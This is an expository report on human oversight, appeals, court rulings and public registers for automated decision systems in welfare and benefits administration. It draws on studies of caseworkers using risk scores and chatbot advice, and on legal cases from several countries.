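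How often officials override a system is a poor guide to whether they can spot its mistakes. Suppose a system flags 1,000 claims as wrong, but only 250 are, so its precision is 25%. Two reviewers each clear 400 of the flagged claims. The first chooses at random and clears 300 correct claims and 100 wrong ones, so precision stays at 25%. The second clears 390 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, which leaves 240 wrong claims among the remaining 600 and raises precision to 40%.

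### What laws and policies ask of reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must be free to use their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, which generally means that the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works and considers other relevant information. The 41 texts aren't a representative sample of the world's rules, since ten concern American risk scores used in criminal justice and child protection.

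Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve the results without really reviewing them. Discretion does little good if people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and he finds that most research shows they are. None of the texts defines "meaningful" precisely, and explanations meant to help reviewers can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. Agencies also tend to adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

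That last argument is strongest when the system forecasts something nobody can yet know, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many mistakes in welfare concern facts that an official could look up. For example, a caseworker in Telangana could find out who owned a car without being better than the software at prediction.

Green also worries that human review shields the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police arrested a man after a false face recognition match, and the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. The written case would have to include test evidence that their staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use.

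### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Green draws partly on his experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, in which people used risk scores in simulated decisions. The scores could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were usually wrong when they departed from them. People who saw a score also gave more weight to risk than to other considerations, without noticing the change. Asking people for a preliminary judgement before showing the score could help.

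More recent work has tested advice from language models. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone. For each question, the other 94 saw a suggestion appear gradually on the screen, as if a chatbot were writing it. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

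Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own and 70% with chatbot suggestions. Even the least accurate chatbots, right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the average to 57%. But individual wrong suggestions greatly lowered accuracy on the questions where they appeared. The table covers the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Share of answers correct | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
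|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| Correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% |
| Wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% |

These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. If a share *a* of its suggestions is correct, caseworkers on easy questions do as well as they would alone when

85*a* + 30(1 − *a*) = 75

so *a* is about 82%. For hard questions the same calculation gives about 16%. Only four of the questions were easy, so the first figure is very uncertain, but an agency could reasonably offer suggestions only on the questions its staff find hard.

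The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They therefore accepted too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many correct ones. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

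*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. Rejecting good advice was again more common than following incorrect advice, which the public did in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The experiment did not measure how often people miss a problem because the system doesn't mention it.

In Snow's interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, most frontline officials said they combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgement, some said they ignored it, and few said they deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, since people may not notice how a score has influenced them. Officials may also stop using a tool. Use of a caseworker chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* concludes that such tools need continued organisational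 support.

Laboratory results are only a rough guide to how officials in a benefits office would behave. Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and they typically spent about 37 seconds on a question. About 37% of the caseworkers failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The caseworkers were also advisers who had no power to refuse a claim. Officials handling real claims can check a doubtful suggestion against the evidence in the file, though they may not do so if they have a large backlog.

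### Reviewers who treat groups differently

Officials may also question a system's advice for some people and accept it for others. In experiments with predictions of teachers' performance, participants did not automatically follow a prediction that other evidence contradicted, and they treated an algorithm's advice much like a human expert's. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Officials who know they might do this may behave differently.

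Green cites studies of real decisions by American judges. The judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Tests of the model alone can't detect bias in how reviewers respond to its advice. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 100 honest people in each of two groups. If reviewers clear 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second, 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second still face wrongful decisions, even though the score treated the groups equally. To detect this, an auditor would need a record of what the system recommended and what the reviewer decided in each case.

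### The faulty score in Allegheny County

The best-known case of staff correcting a system's mistakes is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a trained model has given each family a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

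For a time, a technical fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in a data set of 11,802 reports.

Workers were good at noticing danger that the displayed score didn't reflect. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15% of the rest, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

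False alarms were harder to correct. Workers investigated 57% of the families who had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all families with the label. Below the highest scores, workers treated families whose risk was overestimated much like families with accurate scores. This is less encouraging for benefit claimants, because false alarms are the mistakes that hurt honest claimants.

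De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Workers heard the details of the call and had time to open and read the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so newer staff might do worse. The study was not an experiment, and most of the errors in the scores were small, so it can't establish which of these conditions mattered.

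### Officials with and without a system

It is fairer to compare human reviewers with the same officials working without a system than with an ideal reviewer who catches every mistake. Officials make many mistakes without a system too. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, though that figure probably includes procedural errors as well as wrong outcomes.

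*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field trial that made this comparison for child protection in a Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could see a risk score, similar to Allegheny's, that summarised the family's past contact with services. They did not have to consult or follow it.

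The teams investigated about the same share of families with or without a score available, but children whose families had a score available went to hospital with injuries 21% less often. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, a change in the index at least this large would occur by chance almost 5% of the time, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

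Teams with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had recently changed. The teams had also just heard the new allegation, which the model did not use. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have, but they had to simulate that comparison because the county could not legally let an algorithm decide.

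A language model helped less with unemployment claims in the same state. Magesh and colleagues built a tool that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers when their accounts of why a job ended disagree. Eight officials worked through past claims, using the tool only in some weeks, and produced 788 sets of questions. Reviewers from the agency's quality team, who did not know which sets had been written with the tool, saw no clear difference between those and the rest. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which could easily be chance, although all eight officials called it useful.

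The reviewers also compared these drafts with the questions the agency had originally sent. They preferred the new drafts written without AI in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. The officials in the trial may have been unusually skilled or taken more care because researchers were watching. They also had no backlog. If Magesh and colleagues had compared the tool only with past practice, they would have credited it with an improvement that officials achieved without the tool.

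### What eight minutes allows

Suppose a reviewer receives 60 flagged claims a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has eight minutes for each. That is enough to read the claim and the reason for the flag, but rarely enough to find out whether the flag is right. A proper check of someone's earnings might take an hour:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the claim and the reason for the flag | 8 |
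| Compare payroll records with the claim, period by period | 15 |
| Ask the claimant to explain the difference | 10 |
| Ask the employer for exact dates and pay | 12 |
| Read the replies | 10 |
| Decide and write down the reasons | 5 |
| Total | 60 |

These times are invented, but they show the size of the problem. At an hour each, a reviewer can finish eight claims a day, so the agency needs seven or eight reviewers to keep up with 60. Reviewers also have to wait for answers, and Magesh and colleagues report that fact-finding on an unemployment claim can take weeks.

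An agency with only one reviewer could flag fewer claims or accept a queue that grows by 52 claims a day. If it keeps paying people in the queue, the delay costs the agency money. If it suspends payments before review and the system's precision is 25%, about 39 of the 52 claims added each day belong to honest people, who must wait without their benefit. HMRC had a similar shortage and moved its payroll check to the end of the Child Benefit enquiry because temporary staff could not do the check.

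Mistakes in a short review, like those in a crude data match, do less damage when they only lead to an investigation. The Colorado teams had just minutes for each family, but a false alarm led to a visit from an investigator, who could still find that nothing was wrong.

### Information, freedom to disagree and feedback

Reviewers can correct a system most easily when they have information it lacks. In both child protection studies, staff knew what the caller had just reported. An official who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing. When two databases don't match, the useful extra information is usually in the claimant's documents or the employer's records.

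Officials' freedom to disagree with automated advice probably matters as well, but the evidence is indirect. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a mandatory label, and they investigated most of the families who were given the label by mistake. Colorado's teams didn't need approval, but the two counties differed in other ways, so the approval rule may not explain the difference in their results. An agency that wants a record of overrides could ask officials for reasons whether they accept or reject a flag, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice.

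Feedback has the least evidence, because none of these trials varied how much reviewers learned about their own mistakes. The caseworkers in Los Angeles did not learn from experience alone to tell a good chatbot from a bad one. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake came to rely on it less, and this may lead them to reject good advice. Benefits officials get lopsided feedback, since they may never hear about an honest claimant who gives up.

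An agency could give better feedback by mixing past claims, whose correct answers it already knows, into each reviewer's work. If two of a reviewer's 60 daily cases were false positives that other staff had already investigated fully, the agency would have 200 test cases after 100 working days. If she caught about half, the agency could estimate her success rate to within about 7 percentage points. The agency would also need to include correct flags, or she could score perfectly by clearing everyone. It could find out whether she does better with or without the system's advice by hiding that advice on a random share of the cases.

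## Appeals in case records and court rulings

A claimant often has information that the system and its reviewers lack, such as when her job ended or whether she owns a car. An appeal lets her supply it, but only if she hears about the decision in time and someone with authority listens.

### What an appeal has to include

In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Citron (2008) argued that automated systems decide individual cases and make general rules at the same time. American agencies must give a person notice and an opportunity to be heard when they decide an individual case, and must usually consult the public when they make a general rule. When a programmer misreads a statute, the mistake becomes a rule for everybody without any consultation, and a hearing about one person's case may never uncover it. Citron therefore wanted official quality control to take over part of the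 work of hearings. An earlier proposal by a scholar named Schwartz included notice, access to information, justification and appeal, according to CLPR's *‘Technological Due Process’*.

For a benefit claimant, these ideas lead to five requirements. Agencies described in earlier sections have failed to meet each of them.

| Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | Michigan sent questionnaires to online accounts that claimants no longer used |
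| Reasons | Arkansas's letters did not explain why people had lost hours of care |
| Access to the data and logic | Robodebt notices did not show how the department had calculated the debt |
| Someone with power to change the result | Australian aged care assessors cannot replace their tool's result |
| Payment while the appeal is pending | HMRC stopped Child Benefit before families could reply |

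The reasons for a decision are of limited use in an appeal without the data behind them. If a letter tells a woman that her income is too high, she needs to know the figure, where it came from and which weeks it covers before she can show what went wrong. Sometimes the agency can't tell her. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that many benefits systems kept no audit trail that would help explain a decision. They add that court challenges had limited value because people tend to defer to a computer's findings.

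The best-known rule on payment comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. Medicaid patients who appeal quickly enough can generally keep their existing services until the hearing, but the state may ask them to repay the cost if they lose. That risk probably discourages some people with good cases.

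### How often people appeal and win

The newest figures come from South Africa, where about 8 million people receive the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about $23) a month. In August 2026, Jason Brickhill, a lawyer for two organisations challenging the grant's rules, told the Supreme Court of Appeal that people file a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures. The government's lawyer said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month. If 8 million get the grant and 7 million don't, people file roughly one appeal for every seven refusals. Many of the appeals are probably repeats, since the agency checks people's means every month.

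Many of the original decisions could have been wrong even though the tribunal refused 99% of appeals. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judge, Twala (2025), records that the rules did not allow applicants to submit new evidence on appeal. The tribunal checked the applicant against official databases again, so if a database still wrongly listed someone as employed, she would lose for the same reason as before.

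Claimants win appeals much more often in some other programmes. British tribunals have in recent years found for the claimant in around two-thirds of hearings about Personal Independence Payment. In the United States, the health department's inspector general reported in 2023 that patients in private Medicaid plans had appealed 11% of refusals to authorise treatment, and that the plans had reversed 36% of those appealed. Neither success rate measures software errors, because people make or contribute to many of these decisions.

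| Programme | How someone looked at the case again | Share decided for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, distress grant | A tribunal checked official databases and took no new evidence | about 1% |
| Telangana, cancelled food cards | Officials made new checks after a court order | 7.5% |
| US, private Medicaid plans | The plan reviewed its own refusal | 36% |
| Britain, Personal Independence Payment | An independent tribunal heard the claimant | about two-thirds |
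| Michigan, automatic fraud findings | The agency reviewed the cases after the scandal | 93% |

The programmes also differ in how many of their original decisions were wrong, so the table can't show how much difference a better hearing makes. Still, a low success rate on appeal is weak evidence that the original decisions were accurate when the appeal only repeats the check that produced them.

Less is known about who appeals. In South Africa, both grant applications and appeals were online-only, as legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). People without a phone or an internet connection are therefore probably missing from the appeal figures too.

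### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions, of which 20,000 are wrong. If 5% of the people wronged appeal and 1% of the others do, the agency receives 1,000 valid appeals and 800 invalid ones. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, only the 1,000 valid appeals succeed.

The agency got 20% of its decisions wrong, and 19,000 of the 20,000 mistakes still stand. Its appeal figures are accurate but hide most of these errors, because fewer than 2% of all its decisions led to an appeal and tribunals overturned only 1%. The 56% success rate among appellants overstates the error rate, because people with good cases were more likely to appeal.

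The same appeal figures could also come from a much more accurate agency:

| | Less accurate agency | More accurate agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of wronged people who appeal | 5% | 25% |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions | 80,000 | 96,000 |
| Share of other people who appeal | 1% | 0.83% |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 800 | 800 |

These two agencies' appeal records would look the same. To estimate its error rate, an agency has to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

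South Africa may be an extreme case. The campaigners cited a 2021 report by the research unit SALDRU, which suggested that the grant's checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. If that were still true and 10,000 appeals succeeded each month, a month's appeals would correct about one in 450 wrongful rejections. The two figures are five years apart and both come from the campaigners' side, so the true ratio could be very different.

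The example also gives a rough cost for paying people during an appeal. If the benefit is £100 a week and an appeal takes ten weeks, the agency pays £800,000 to the 800 people who eventually lose, though it can recover some of that money. If it stops payments instead, 1,000 people with valid claims each go £1,000 short until they win. More people would probably appeal if their payments continued, including some with weak cases, so short waits make the policy much cheaper.

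### South Africa's ruling on the distress grant

The South African system relies on data matches and a fixed income limit, and Twala does not describe any machine learning. The software looks for the applicant in tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records. It also checks with the bank how much money entered the applicant's account that month. If the total is above R624, the agency refuses the grant. A woman with no income would lose it if a neighbour deposited R700 in her account for her to buy the neighbour's groceries.

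The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case as a public-interest challenge. Both sides accepted that the official databases were unreliable because agencies did not update them regularly. The government still expected applicants to get their own records corrected, which Judge Twala called absurd. In January 2025 he struck down the rules authorising the database and bank checks, and held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He also ruled that people must be able to apply at an office as well as online.

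He deleted the word "not" from a regulation on what people may rely on in an appeal, so that they could bring new evidence. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. The Treasury had defended the bank check partly by saying that people could appeal if it wrongly excluded them. That argument is hard to accept because the appeal could not consider what a deposit was for.

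Much of the ruling concerns money. Twala found that the government had budgeted for only 10.5 million people despite estimating that more than 18.3 million qualified, and concluded that it was using the checks to keep the number of recipients down. He declined to set a new grant amount but ordered the government to produce a plan for raising the grant.

The government's lawyers told the appeal court that the wider changes would cost R93 billion to R109 billion. They also said that online checks prevent fraud and that payments would stop if the court forced the department to redesign them. In its appeal papers, the Treasury argues that Twala wrongly treated a temporary measure as a general grant against poverty, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. These are serious objections to a larger grant, but weaker ones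 to letting a claimant show that a database is wrong.

GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports that Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had still not ruled on 25 November, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. South African law normally suspends an order during an appeal, and at the time of the hearing the grant was still R370 and the income limit R624. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 but is delaying a permanent replacement until the court decides.

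### Rulings on formulas, scores and source code

Courts elsewhere have approached automated decisions through privacy, due process, data protection and freedom of information, and claimants get something different from each.

The Dutch case against SyRI concerned privacy. SyRI combined data from tax, welfare and other authorities, replaced people's names with codes, and compared the records with a secret risk model. It then revealed the identities of those it marked as suspicious. Six organisations, including a trade union and a council representing benefit claimants, sued the state. In February 2020 a court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the state had not shown the risk model or the algorithm even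 to the judges. The court could still rule because it was judging the legislation and its safeguards, not whether SyRI had flagged the right people.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court in Idaho examined how well a formula set Medicaid care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state's Medicaid programme at first refused to explain cuts because it considered the formula a trade secret. After the claimants obtained the formula, their experts found serious problems in the data and statistics behind it. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and so violated due process. He told the state to improve the formula and test it regularly, and found fault with the appeal process. The case was a class action, so the ruling covered thousands of people who had not sued in their own names.

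EU data protection law restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after a German credit agency gave them a poor score. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency may not be able to avoid these rules by having staff approve whatever a risk-scoring system recommends. It is less clear whether a score that only leads to an investigation affects people seriously enough for the rules to apply.

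*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court decided that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

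In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court granted journalists at Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, the government's energy discount software. The government had refused, citing intellectual property and security. The court held that neither reason justified keeping the code secret, given the public's interest in checking software used to decide on social rights. The ruling did not award the discount to anyone BOSCO had wrongly refused.

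### The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most AI systems that help authorities decide on benefits count as high-risk.

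This right covers decisions in which an official took part, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. But the Act excludes systems that run on fixed rules, so the right probably doesn't cover systems like BOSCO or Robodebt. The right also doesn't entitle the claimant to the code, other people's results or a new decision.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so a postponement would probably delay the right as well.

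### Whether access to evidence wins cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that explanations help people much less than evidence does. He collected 168 disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025 and recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained about the system and whether they had won, counting sizeable settlements and regulators' findings as wins. Challengers with at least some evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 finished cases, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Challengers lost all four cases in which the organisation had given a detailed explanation but no evidence.

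Stewart classes 30 of the cases as disputes over government benefits.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If access made no difference, both failures would be among the three finished cases without access only about 1% of the time. Selection is a bigger worry than chance, because lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly explains much of the pattern and does not claim that access causes success.

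The coding has problems too. Stewart did all of it himself, and his tables give different counts, 11 and 13, for the finished cases without access. At least five of the 30 cases aren't about benefits, including disputes over British exam grades, visa applications and the Post Office's accounting software. He also records SyRI as a case with full access, although its risk model stayed secret. Counting it as a case without access would raise the success rate for that group from one in three to two in four. The 30 cases support the conclusion that challengers who win have usually seen some evidence, but they can't show how many more claimants would win if agencies had to provide it.

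Stewart proposes a right to test the system without going to court. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see whether the result changes. With this right, a welfare recipient under Robodebt could have entered her real employment dates and seen the debt disappear. For fraud detection, Stewart would give this access only to licensed representatives, so that cheats could not use the tests to learn how to avoid detection. He sorts areas such as housing, credit and advertising into three levels of access but doesn't say which level would apply to benefits.

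Such a test could show a South African applicant that she was refused because of a R700 deposit, but she would still need a tribunal willing to hear her explain that the money wasn't hers.

### How claimants view a right of appeal

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested whether a right of appeal makes people more comfortable with automated decisions. The study involved 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit. Participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was often faster but wrongly rejected more people. Some also learned that anyone who felt wrongly rejected could ask a human for redress.

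Participants believed that they could appeal, but this made no statistically significant difference to their willingness to let the program decide. The estimated effect was 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.07. The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says that the information about appeals slightly increased trust, which is more than the paper supports. Claimants were less willing than other participants to let the program decide, by nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale.

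The survey left out how long an appeal would take, whether payments would continue and how often people won. Participants may have expected a slow process that people rarely win. The result is therefore weak evidence of how claimants would respond to an appeal that met all five requirements, but it suggests that an agency won't win people over just by mentioning that they can appeal.

### Individual appeals and collective remedies

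An individual appeal works well for a mistake about one person, such as a stranger's car listed on their record. That person can explain the mistake, and nobody else's case depends on the answer. When the mistake is in a rule or a shared database, an individual appeal corrects only that person's case.

In the earlier example, 15,000 of the agency's 20,000 wrong decisions might come from one coding error. If 5% of the people affected by that error appeal and win, 750 get their money and 14,250 don't. If the agency corrects the code and reruns all 100,000 cases, it can fix all 15,000 at once. The other 5,000 mistakes still need individual appeals, because they have nothing in common that a search could find.

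Agencies can also keep a bad rule in place by conceding to the few people who appeal, as the Australian department that ran Robodebt did. A class action or public-interest suit is harder to stop this way, because paying one person doesn't end it.

Collective cases also have serious drawbacks. They need lawyers, money and an organisation willing to wait. Almost two years after the South African judgment, nobody had received extra money as a result of its orders, whereas a working appeal process could have helped individual applicants within weeks. Settlements also tend to compensate people only roughly for their losses, as in Michigan, where an equal share would have been about $500 each. And when a case covers millions of people, the cost gives the government a strong reason to fight it.

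A collective remedy also reaches fewer people if they have to apply for it. India's Supreme Court ordered new checks of cancelled food cards in Telangana, but applications covered only about a quarter of the cards. HMRC, by contrast, used payroll records it already held to restore Child Benefit to thousands of families without waiting for them to prove anything.

Agencies could combine the two approaches by treating each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. When a claimant wins because of a coding error or an outdated database, the agency would search for everyone else affected by the same fault and correct their cases without being asked. This is close to the official quality control that Citron wanted. It takes little work when a search can identify the people affected. If officials had to recheck all 100,000 decisions by hand at an hour each, it would take about 60 people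 a year, so the agency would do better to start with a random sample of a few hundred.

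## Counting and monitoring hundreds of systems

An agency has to know which of its systems apply a faulty rule before it can find everyone the rule affected. Registers can help identify those systems, but someone still has to check decisions to find out how often a system gets them wrong.

### What the registers list

The Dutch register takes entries from national, regional and local government. On 5 June 2026 it held 1,450 entries, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Of these, 41 were listed as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful" algorithms and the rest as other algorithms. Amsterdam had 69 entries, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined the register without publishing any, and only 2 of the 25 regional public health services had published one. The register doesn't show whether bodies without entries use no algorithms or haven't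 listed them. In January 2025 members of parliament asked the government to look into making registration a legal duty, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

Britain had published 125 algorithmic transparency records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Central government departments and their associated public bodies must publish these records, while local councils are only encouraged to. Each record has a plain summary for the public and a detailed part for experts. Departments can withhold information that might harm law enforcement or a supplier's business, or help people game a system, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. An agency could use any of these reasons to withhold details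 of a fraud score, although the Department for Work and Pensions has published a description of its model for Universal Credit advances.

The US federal inventory is larger, listing 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies for 2025, about half of them deployed or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The inventory also leaves out state governments, which administer Medicaid, food benefits and unemployment insurance, so systems like Michigan's MiDAS don't appear in it. Canada's federal government launched a register of more than 400 AI systems in November 2025.

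### How definitions change the count

The Dutch register has more than eleven times as many entries as the British one, though Britain has almost four times as many people. This is weak evidence about which country automates more, because the Dutch count includes municipalities and minor tools, and some software appears more than once. Two entries use identical words to describe a tool for blacking out personal data, probably because two public bodies use the same product. The register also still lists Amsterdam's Smart Check, three years after the city abandoned it.

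Even one country's figures can be hard to compare from year to year. Global Government Forum reports that US government uses of AI grew by 105%, from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth lower because agencies had added late entries for 2024, raising that year's total to 2,133. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the remaining increase, and the agency said this was mainly because it had changed what it reported.

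The most important choice for benefit claimants is whether to count systems that follow fixed rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, excludes systems that follow only rules written by people but includes trained models, however simple. Robodebt, MiDAS's automatic findings and the Arkansas care formula would probably fall outside this definition. Britain's guidance describes an "algorithmic tool" as something that uses "complex algorithms", so it is unclear whether HMRC would have to list a data match with a fixed cut-off, such as its travel check. The Dutch register includes some rule-based systems.

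OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to describe each system's purpose, outputs, supplier and data, and to list any demographic variables the model uses. If a system is in use and the agency considers it high-impact, the agency must also state whether it has tested the system, monitors it and offers an appeal. Most of these questions are multiple choice, and none requires an error rate. An agency can therefore report that it monitors a system without revealing what it found.

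OMB reviews the entries, and agencies may not withhold one just to avoid embarrassment, but mistakes still get through. In an earlier review of 23 agencies, the federal auditor, GAO, recommended that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon's image recognition software appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the 2024 one. Its journalists could spot this only because the software had been listed before, so a system that an agency has never listed is much harder to find.

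### Whether an entry helps a claimant

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies one register entry in detail to see what outsiders can learn from a register. The entry describes Avola, a tool that a Dutch municipality uses to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that its designers based on the law and involves no machine learning, but the municipality still labels it high-risk.

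The study's eight participants were four municipal employees, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from campaigning organisations. They used the entry to draw a map of how the municipality runs and supervises Avola. The entry names the databases and laws behind the tool, explains how to complain, and states that caseworkers make the final decision. But participants couldn't tell from the entry how the municipality handles complaints in practice, or whether caseworkers have time to disagree with the tool. One participant from the ombudsman's office said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

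The entry also states that the municipality has assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but doesn't give the findings. De Troya and colleagues obtained the rights assessment and found no evidence of violations. When asked which error measures it used, the municipality said that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". It did not track errors, so it had no good basis for calling them marginal.

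No claimants took part, so the study can't directly show whether they would understand the entry. They would probably find it at least as hard as the professionals did. Even a perfect entry describes how a system works in general, while a claimant who has lost her benefit needs to know which of her records the system used and whether they were right. De Troya and colleagues think registers should do more for ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners, who can act for claimants. That seems realistic if the entries contain enough evidence to act on. The researchers also cite work suggesting that filling in a register makes agencies take stock of their own systems, which may be the most useful effect of filling it in.

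Entries can also go out of date. Amsterdam last edited its Smart Check entry nearly two years after ending the pilot, but did not add the results.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act requires much more than a register, but most of its duties for benefit systems have not started. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A benefits agency could keep using an existing risk score for almost four more years before these duties apply.

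The company or agency that develops a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and build in automatic logs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that the developer must also register the system in an EU database. The public authority that uses the system must register that use separately. Before first using the system, the authority must assess its effects on fundamental rights, setting out who it will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The authority must then notify a regulator of the results.

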